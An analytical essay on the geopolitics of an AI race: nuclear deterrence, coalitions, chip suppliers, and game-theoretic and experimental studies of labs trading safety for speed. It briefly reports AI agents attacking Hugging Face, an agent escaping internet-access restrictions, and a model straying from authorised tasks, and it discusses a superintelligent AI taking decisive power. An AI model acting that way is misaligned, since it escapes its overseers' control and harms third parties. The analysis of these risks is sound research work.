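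Military victory also doesn't guarantee domination. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the political results it wanted. Iraq is a mixed case, because American forces removed Saddam Hussein in 2003 but then spent years fighting an insurgency. Aschenbrenner could reply that those wars depended on soldiers and on voters' patience, and that an occupier with millions of robotic police would depend less on both.

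### How large the lead would have to be

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the assumption that reaching some particular level of AI lets a country dominate every country below it. They suggest that if capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Dominance would then depend on the size of the lead, and the first country to reach a given level might gain very little.

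Theft makes a large lead hard to maintain. Suppose that domination takes a lead of 15 capability levels, and that the leader climbs two levels a month while the follower climbs one. The leader would have that lead in 15 months. But if the follower steals the leader's model every six months, the gap never exceeds six levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-point scale of security on which only the top level can stop the best-resourced state hackers. People generally put AI companies at level two or three, and the authors doubt that any fix could get the companies to level four or five within a few months.

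There are good objections to this argument. AI could help defenders more than thieves, as the two philosophers concede. A thief also needs enough chips to run what it steals. And in an intelligence explosion, the leader might gain all 15 levels between one theft and the next.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the last point by arguing that an explosion would make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case no state would have the advantage. This may be true, but the follower would still have reason to worry.

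### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to domination. A state has a second-strike capability if it can still destroy its attacker's cities after being hit. When two enemies both have one, neither can attack the other without risking its own destruction, which is known as mutual assured destruction. A state could try to escape this condition with a counterforce strike, an attempt to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before it can launch them. The blogger pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable every other state's arsenal at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage. For the United States, that would mean disabling Russia's arsenal as well as China's, although Russia is a minor competitor in AI.

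Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would let a state disable a rival's nuclear weapons. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones to sneak in and sabotage weapons, and thousands of interceptors to target each missile that was still launched.

To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to stop almost every missile. Suppose the rival has 100 nuclear missiles and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If missile defences then stop 90 percent of the survivors, the chance that nothing gets through rises to about 90 percent. The attacker would still have a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. Aschenbrenner notes that Israel and its allies stopped 99 percent of an Iranian barrage of about 300 missiles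 and drones. That was a great success against conventional explosives, but if all 300 had been nuclear, three would have got through.

Fearon argues in his chapter of the Perry World House collection that AGI, in which he includes superintelligence, won't overcome these odds. An attacker could never test the whole operation, so it couldn't know whether its 99 percent was really 99 or 80. The failures might also be linked, because one mistaken assumption about the enemy's decoys could leave a whole class of missiles intact. The defender would also adapt.

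**Submarines.** The attacker would have to find and sink all of a rival's missile submarines at about the same time. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how AI might help by picking out faint wakes or tiny differences in water temperature. But it also suggests that a navy could send out underwater drones that imitate a submarine, so that the attacker finds too many targets. Fearon reports a colleague's idea that countries could keep submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, where enemy navies can't follow. That would take time, since a navy would have to build its submarines for Baikal or Qinghai on the lake's shores.

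**Mobile launchers.** Trucks carrying missiles can move, hide and mix with decoys, and bombers can disperse or stay in the air. Even in the Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's example of overwhelming superiority, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and the US Air Force couldn't confirm in its own survey afterwards that the aircraft had destroyed a single one.

**Missile defence.** Fearon thinks a perfect shield is even less likely than a perfect first strike. Hypersonic missiles and weapons in partial orbit can change course at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict, and cheap decoys multiply the number of objects a defender has to track. States can also deliver bombs without missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate state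 could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

**Cyberattack.** The first atomic bombs contained no computing equipment, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, so a state can build weapons that give hackers little to attack. The networks that carry orders are more exposed. Fearon suggests isolating them more strictly from other networks and relying on printed tables of random codes. He adds that an attack on communications would probably disable an arsenal only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

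A rival with greater wealth and better conventional weapons can't conquer a state that keeps its nuclear deterrent. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win, even if it is much weaker. A state that leads in AI might therefore win a dispute over an island, but not one over who governs in Beijing or Washington.

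The most serious objection to Fearon's argument is that, as *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns, countries take very long to modify their strategic defences and might not keep up if AI greatly accelerates science. The US Navy, for example, has been working on its next class of missile submarine since about 2010 and doesn't expect the first one to go on patrol until around 2030. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that AI-assisted research could change the prospects of a counterforce strike by the mid-2030s, when that submarine would still be fairly new.

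Some countermeasures are much quicker than building a submarine. Within days or weeks, a state can disperse its launchers, put out decoys or start keeping bombers in the air. AI may also improve the state's deceptions as fast as it improves the enemy's sensors. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has called AI a potential "fog of war machine" for this reason. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons.

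Nuclear deterrence would very probably survive a lead of a few months. A lead of several years, combined with a boom in robot production, would threaten it much more, and nobody can say with confidence whether it would survive. Deterrence protects only the nine states that have nuclear weapons and the allies they are prepared to defend, so a leader could dominate a large part of the world and still have to bargain with the other nuclear powers.

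### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949. Those four years are the best available test of what a state can do with a revolutionary weapon that no other state has.

American thinkers and officials discussed two ways to make the US nuclear advantage permanent, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which retells Bostrom's account. One was to threaten the Soviet Union with a nuclear attack and, if necessary, carry it out. The mathematician John von Neumann supported preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, also supported it at times. The other was to place nuclear technology under an international authority. The United States proposed this in 1946 in the Baruch Plan, which would have stopped permanent members of the UN Security Council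 from vetoing punishment for countries that broke the rules. Stalin refused because the United States and its friends could have outvoted him.

The nuclear monopoly gave the United States little power to compel other states. Japan surrendered days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though the Soviet Union had also just declared war on it. President Truman later claimed that an ultimatum had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, but historians have found no record of one. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The Americans sent B-29 bombers to Britain, and Soviet forces didn't shoot down the aircraft supplying the city, so the bomb may have discouraged them from going further. But it didn't prevent the blockade or stop the Soviet nuclear programme.

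One reason the United States didn't attack is that it had very few bombs: 9 in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. The Soviet Union had just survived a German invasion that killed more than 20 million of its people. In May 1949 an American military committee examined a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities and concluded that this wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, or seriously weaken its army's ability to advance into Western Europe. In terms of the five steps, the United States had the weapon but hadn't yet built enough bombs. An attack would also have done enormous moral and political damage, and the government thought it had more time than it did.

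An AI leader would be in a worse position than the United States was when it alone had nuclear weapons. China and Russia can now retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1946. The American monopoly also lasted four years, whereas AI followers have usually trailed by months.

In other ways, an AI leader might find its advantage easier to use. It could copy a cyber weapon instantly, whereas bombs have to be built one at a time. *Dialogue Review* also suggests that if a state could disarm everyone else without killing anybody, much of the moral objection to doing so would disappear. A government that would never have burned 70 cities might be willing to disable a rival's missiles.

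Bostrom gives further reasons why a superintelligent AI with such an advantage would be more likely than a human government to use it. People don't usually bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and human organisations have to worry about internal splits and betrayal. An AI might have neither inhibition. But these reasons apply only if the AI makes the decision, in which case the state that built it has already lost control.

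The end of the nuclear monopoly was also easy to detect. Aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test, though some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the test had happened. The Modern War Institute essay points out that there is no comparable way to detect superintelligence. A leader might therefore not know that it had a decisive advantage, or that it had lost one. This uncertainty should make a cautious government reluctant to gamble, but it could also frighten the follower into attacking a leader that posed no immediate danger, a risk discussed in a later section.

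### When other countries combine against the leader

So far the contest has had two sides, but other countries can change the result by joining one of them. Joining the weaker side to hold back the stronger is called balancing, and joining the stronger side is called bandwagoning.

Suppose four powers have 45, 30, 15 and 10 percent of the world's military and economic strength. If the three weaker powers combine, they outweigh the leader by 55 to 45. But if even the smallest joins the leader instead, the leader's side has 55 percent, which is enough to make it secure. The opposing coalition therefore needs all three members to stay. If each were 80 percent likely to do so, independently of the others, the coalition would hold only about half the time.

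The smallest power can demand as much from the leader as the second-largest can, since the support of either would give the leader a majority. But the leader needs partners only while it has less than half of the total strength. If its strength grows by a little over 22 percent while the others' stays the same, it reaches 50 percent and the others can no longer outweigh it. Real power can't be added up this simply. Allies quarrel, and a country with 10 percent of the world's strength and a secure nuclear arsenal is much harder to conquer than that figure suggests.

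Some people expect that no one project will dominate, because there will always be rivals only slightly less powerful than the frontrunner, and they will form coalitions to balance against it. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) disputes this view. History suggests that such coalitions may be slow to form. Austria and Prussia both sent troops to help Napoleon invade Russia in 1812, before joining the coalition that defeated him two years later.

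States also don't automatically oppose whoever is strongest. The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in the 1980s that they balance against threats, which depend on distance and intentions as well as power. This explains the founding of NATO in 1949 well. The United States was then the strongest country in the world and the only one with the bomb, but most of Western Europe allied with it because the Soviet army was closer and more frightening.

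If the United States led in AI, China would be the most likely to resist, probably with Russia's help. Japan, South Korea and most of Europe rely on American protection and would have strong reasons to stay on the American side. India has long avoided committing to either side, and the Gulf states want both American chips and Chinese trade. If China led, Japan and India would probably move closer to the United States, since both have territorial disputes with China. If the United States used its lead to try to dictate to its allies, it might lose some of them, although they would have few other places to turn for protection.

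A leader can also win support by sharing the benefits of AI. Mateusz quotes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead and then offer the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in exchange for their backing. In the four-power example, the leader would offer these benefits to the third or fourth power in return for joining it.

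People who compare superintelligence to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs tend to overlook how much the Spaniards depended on allies. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, one reader noted that a few hundred men had defeated millions, and others replied that disease had helped the Spaniards and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. Most of the army that besieged the Aztec capital in 1521 came from peoples who hated Aztec rule and expected to do well afterwards, but were mostly disappointed.

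Countries can also protect themselves without joining either side. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient instead of relying entirely on reaching AGI first. They draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers became safer once each could survive a first strike.

### The countries that make the chips

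A few countries that are unlikely to build the best AI control things that the leader needs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the great majority of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print them. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in printing, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

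These suppliers have leverage that a balancing coalition lacks, because a single indispensable supplier can halt the chip supply by refusing to deliver, while a coalition needs every member to stay. If a leader's stock of compute would otherwise triple in a year, a complete stop in deliveries would leave it with a third of what it had planned. The chips it already had would keep working, so the threat of a cutoff would be much more useful before the decisive stage of the race than during it.

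Japan tried something similar in July 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea during a political dispute. Korean companies found other suppliers and developed some of the materials themselves, and chip production continued. Replacing ASML would be far harder, as China's experience shows.

The suppliers also depend on the United States. ASML's best machines use a light source made in San Diego, which helps explain why the Dutch government went along with American pressure not to sell them to China. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence, and Taiwan could hardly cut off supplies to the country it expects to protect it from invasion. The suppliers' leverage over Washington is therefore weaker than their market share suggests, and they would be more likely to use it to ask for access to advanced AI or firmer promises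 of protection than to stop the United States from leading.

The influence that smaller countries have as suppliers to the chip industry may also decline. TSMC began producing advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, and each new chip factory in the United States makes the country a little less dependent on Taiwan. China is under much greater pressure and is trying to stop depending on the same suppliers. If either country made everything it needed for advanced chips at home, smaller countries would lose one of their few means of influencing how the leader in AI uses its power.

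## How racing trades safety for speed

A lead in AI is useful to a state only if the systems do what the state wants. Testing a model, finding out how it works and correcting its faults take time and compute that a developer could use to build a stronger one. A competitor that expects to lose by being careful may therefore become less careful, and its rivals may do the same. Economists and philosophers have modelled this trade-off, and researchers have tested a simple version of it on people and on AI models. They studied how all the competitors behave under pressure, not whether competition selects the most reckless of them.

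### The leader's choice in a close race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this tradeoff. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone.

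A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins as long as nothing goes wrong. If *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower has two options:

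- **Let the leader win.** The leader succeeds safely with probability *s*, so this is worth s(1 − e) to the follower.
- **Overtake.** The follower makes up the distance by cutting its own safety to just under s − D. It then wins, which is worth about s − D.

The follower holds back if s(1 − e) is at least as large as s − D, which simplifies to

s ≤ D / e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses the smaller of 1 and D/e.

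With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise the level to 0.4, and the risk falls to 60 percent. At 0.4, the follower's payoff is 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower would get 0.3 by overtaking and only 0.25 by holding back, so it would overtake.

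Doubling the lead (*D*) reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the enmity (*e*). The model therefore supports both Dario Amodei's argument that democracies need a large lead in order to slow down and arguments for better relations with China. But people who believe that the free world's survival depends on beating China have an *e* close to 1, so they would need a very large lead before it made sense for them to be careful.

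The EA Forum wiki entry *AI race* points out that the model applies to any technology where the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and can speed up by relaxing precautions. Either condition could fail in AI. Followers have usually caught up within months, so the prize for being first may be small. Some safety work also improves the product, since customers want a model that follows instructions, and a team has no reason to cut precautions that speed it up. In the model, any lead, however small, also guarantees a win. If the result depended partly on luck, a leader could choose a safety level above D/e.

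### More racers and more information

According to *Racing to the precipice*, extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more to the result than skill does. With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer together, which leaves the leader less room for safety. The table shows the average risk of disaster if enmity is 1, everyone's capability is known, and capabilities are spread evenly at random over a narrow or a wide range:

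| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities from 0 to 1 (risk-taking matters more) | 67 percent | 83 percent |
| Capabilities from 0 to 4 (skill matters more) | 23 percent | 45 percent |

The number of racers matters even if all of them try to be responsible, because they can disagree about what is safe. Rendall and colleagues refer to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines what happens. If five developers each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and erred independently, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 41 percent.

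The model's most surprising result is that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, lists its three cases: teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. If two teams have capabilities between 0 and 1 and enmity of 1, and neither knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50 percent. The average risk rises to 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities.

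A team that doesn't know how close the race is has less reason to cut safety, because a small cut changes the result only if the race is close. If the team learns that the gap is 0.05, it cuts almost all of its safety work, and the risk rises to 95 percent. Learning the gap makes the race safer only when the gap is more than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

This result complicates the case for governments studying their rivals more closely. Better intelligence would correct an exaggerated fear of a rival that is far behind, as it eventually did with the missile gap. But if the rival really is close, knowing this could make both sides less careful.

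### Rivals that can watch and respond

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once and cannot react. Real developers can speed up or slow down every week and can see some of what their rivals are doing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race of this kind between two firms.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable of the two firms' systems is ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

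The economists compare racing with "pacing", in which the firms stay level with safety research. Under pacing, the leading firm can wait for its rival to catch up, and the two then advance together.

Suppose that α is 40 percent a year at full speed, β is 30 percent, and safety research advances at half of full speed. When the leading system is ahead of safety, the risk of disaster is a constant rate per year. The results depend on two thresholds:

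- **Below 5 percent a year, only racing is an equilibrium.** If both firms race, each gains an extra 20 percent a year from its own progress and loses 15 percent to its rival's. The net gain of 5 percent is more than the risk costs them.
- **Between 5 and 20 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria.** Both firms would be better off pacing. But if a leader slows down while its rival races on, it gives up the whole 20 percent from its own extra progress, which is more than the risk it avoids.
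- **Above 20 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.** A leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

In general, the thresholds are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. The middle range resembles the stag hunt described earlier. In one of the paper's worked examples, a leader that slows down when its rival does not loses only about 1.5 percent of the value it would have had from racing, but that is enough to keep both firms racing.

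Below the lower threshold, the firms see no dilemma, because both prefer racing to pacing. They count only the profits they would lose in a disaster and ignore the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of that harm into account.

Faster safety research also favours pacing. If it advanced at 90 percent of full speed instead of half, the thresholds in the example would fall to 1 and 4 percent a year, because a firm would gain much less by going faster than safety allows. But this doesn't guarantee restraint, since there can still be a range in which firms race only because they expect each other to. Starting late also works against pacing, because if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader would rather keep racing than wait for safety to catch up.

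Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If a firm releases each system some time after building it, and its rival can see only released systems, the firm can race in secret and gain a lead it can keep before the rival notices and starts racing too. If the firms in the example discount future profits at 15 percent a year and the risk of disaster is 10 percent a year, they can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about 3.3 years between building and release. If the risk is 6 percent, the limit is only about eight months.

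Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators such as METR track their internal systems. In their model, a firm that sees its rival speeding up can respond, and the prospect of a response discourages the rival from speeding up. Information is dangerous in Armstrong's model, by contrast, because a team that learns how close its rival is can respond only by cutting safety. Governments would therefore benefit most from information that quickly shows whether the other side has abandoned restraint.

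### Gan's estimate of how much faster rivals go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of competition using a model of three labs. The model covers the period from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. Going slower gives safety research more time, but it also means spending longer with systems that are already dangerous.

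In his main case, competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held them all to the share of research that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

The difference comes from how much safer another month has to make the world before a lab will accept the delay. Gan measures this as a reduction in cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risks of catastrophe. Under the common rule, a month of delay has to remove only 0.25 percent, enough to make up for receiving the rewards a month later. For a competing lab, the figure is

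Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3 percent, or 33 times as much.

The formula includes two reasons for a lab to hurry. The first is that the labs share the hazard. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because the other two labs' stakes are also at risk, and this raises the figure from 0.25 to 0.75 percent. The second is the prize for finishing first, which adds 7.5 percent. With these numbers, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

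| Case | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three competing labs | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Three labs, no prize for being early | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| Common rule | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |
| Two competing labs | 11 percent | 27.7 months | 53 percent |
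| Four or five competing labs | 95 percent | 14.6 months | 81 percent |

Removing the prize lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. This share depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes. If he first makes each lab count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The prize's share averages 65 percent across the two orders. The causes reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores most of the danger is freer to pursue the prize.

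The effect of extra labs also depends on whether each one adds its own hazard. Gan keeps the industry's total hazard fixed when he adds a lab. If each new lab brings its own hazard instead, labs don't necessarily race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculated, from one lab to five.

### How much Gan's assumptions decide

The 18 months in Gan's comparison is an assumption. He took it, along with the 75 percent chance of catastrophe, from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that presents the numbers as judgements. He also assumed that competing labs use half of their compute for capability research, and chose the value of κ that produces this result. The model therefore can't be used to confirm that labs race this fast, only to calculate what incentives would make them do so and how they would behave under other rules.

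The 69-month figure depends on how much extra time helps safety. Gan set this so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent, another figure from the AI Futures Project. If safety research achieved nothing, a delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down.

Some results hold up better than others when the inputs change. With a full-speed period of 36 months instead of 18, the common rule still produces a long delay, to 84 months. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75, the rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, but the average share due to the prize falls from 65 to 44 percent. If the chance is below about 12 percent, the calibration stops working, because labs would use more than half their compute for research even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent,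 though those don't assume a race at full speed. People who accept such low figures should expect less benefit from removing the prize.

In the model, one careful lab also can't reduce the risk much by itself. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if all three followed it.

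In Gan's model, more safety research reduces the risk, but competition undoes part of the benefit. If every lab raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the labs respond by racing harder, and the risk falls only from 75 to about 54 percent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord calls for controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it can reduce the risk somewhat but not slow the race.

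Gan finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. This result is hard to apply to rival states because the discoveries would also reach foreign competitors, which Gan does not consider. A government that tried to slow its own companies this way would give up its country's lead.

### People playing the race

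Models show what competitors would do if they calculated correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people actually do. The study recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned them 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, but the more often they had chosen Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback and lose everything. If the winner had chosen Unsafe in every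 round, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The researchers' main prediction, which they registered in advance, was that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found practically no difference. They also expected a player's general willingness to take risks, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

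The 10 percent group was added later and behaved differently from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference. The regressions suggest less Unsafe play at the higher risks, while a figure caption reports more.

The finding in the paper's title is weak and came from an exploratory analysis done after the predictions had failed. In one version of the analysis, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26 percent if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out the player's first choice (p = 0.113). If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

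The opponent's behaviour was a much better predictor. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 1.8 times as high, other things being equal. This fits the idea that players act recklessly to imitate their opponents or defend themselves, though the analysis can't establish that one player's choice caused the other's.

The experiment was also a poor model of an AI disaster, because a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much racing increases risk-taking. Researchers would need a comparison group of players who developed the technology without rivals.

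### AI models playing the race

Both researchers then joined a larger team that had AI models play the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent of the time.

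The effect of falling behind also varied by model. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84 and 87 percent. Adding players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16 percent of decisions with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. However, the payoffs changed with the number of players, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size.

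Instructions affected the models' choices far more than position in the race did. When the researchers described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very unwilling, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A government that used such a model to simulate a crisis could get almost any answer it wanted by changing how it described the other side.

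Some models may not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of a separate, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but could work out how the state of the race would change only 22 percent of the time. The experiment is therefore a useful warning about simulations with AI players, but it offers almost no evidence about how companies or governments would behave.

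### What the companies did in 2026

A recent change at Anthropic offers some evidence of how competition affects real developers. In February 2026, the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to Armstrong's model, in which the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

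The American government has continued to encourage speed. In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies urged caution, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Companies also use the rivalry with China to resist regulation. *Against racing to AGI* gives the example of OpenAI, which argued that rules on copyrighted material would damage America's chances in the race.

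There is also evidence of restraint. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it halted training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. It then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, despite having weakened its pledge.

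These pauses are hard to reconcile with the simplest account of the race, in which a company that stops even briefly loses everything. OpenAI delayed a valuable product while its competitors were free to continue. It may have believed that being first was worth less than people say, or that the danger was greater.

But OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons to stop. A model that breaks into other companies' computers exposes its maker to lawsuits and investigations, and few customers would want it. Much of that harm falls on the developer, as it did on the players in the experiment. But if a model slightly raises the risk of a worldwide disaster, most of the harm would fall on others, and nobody would see it until too late. OpenAI's pauses came after visible incidents, so they show that companies respond to harm they can see, but they are much weaker evidence that a company would stop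 because of a danger that was still theoretical.

Anthropic's change of policy is also ambiguous, because it shows that the company didn't want to be committed to stopping alone, but not that it would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh report that when Mr Amodei called for slower development in September, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who run rival developers, voiced support. One would expect this from firms that would slow down if the others did, but also from firms that wanted good publicity or, as the critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn, regulation that protected them from newcomers.

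### From companies to states

Most of this evidence concerns companies, and a race between states could be more dangerous or less. States have more to fear from losing than companies, so in Armstrong's terms the enmity between them can be much higher. Rendall and colleagues think officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They add that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research, and would encourage secrecy, which hinders public debate about the risks.

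In a disaster, a government would lose the people it is supposed to protect, which is a greater loss than a company's future profits. If governments took this seriously, they would prefer to race over a smaller range of risks than companies do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but the players in their model care only about profit.

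A government can impose a common rule on its companies and inspect them for compliance, but no authority can do the same to the United States and China. Restraint between them would therefore have to depend on what each can see the other doing and how it can respond. States are also better than companies at keeping secrets. Researchers move between companies and talk, and outside evaluators have already worked inside Anthropic, but neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors the same access to a military project.

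The behaviour of companies is therefore a better guide to races within a country than to the race between countries. Companies' behaviour also depends on what their government allows. OpenAI could pause its training because no law or contract stopped it. A government that believed it was in a race for survival might not leave that decision to a company.

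## The argument that competition selects the least constrained actor

Pressure can make every competitor in a race less careful. A bleaker claim is that competition also favours whoever slows down least for caution, law or conscience. If so, the winner of the AI race would tend to be the competitor that most people least want to win. Writers have made this argument about tribes, states, companies and AI systems, and it is more convincing for some than for others.

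### Tribes and states

The American writer Andrew Schmookler illustrated the argument with a story in his 1984 book *The Parable of the Tribes*. Several tribes live within reach of one another, and all want peace except one, which wants to conquer. It attacks one neighbour, kills the people and takes their land. It defeats another and puts the survivors to work. A third tribe flees to somewhere poor and remote, and the aggressor moves into its old home. A fourth decides to fight back, but to succeed it has to adopt the aggressor's weapons and organisation.

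The aggressor's way of life spreads in all four cases, although most of the tribes prefer peace. Schmookler concludes that no tribe can choose peace for the group, but "anyone can impose upon all the necessity for power". He defines power as the ability to get one's way against the will of others. The parable depends on anarchy, which here means only that there is no authority above the tribes that could stop the aggressor.

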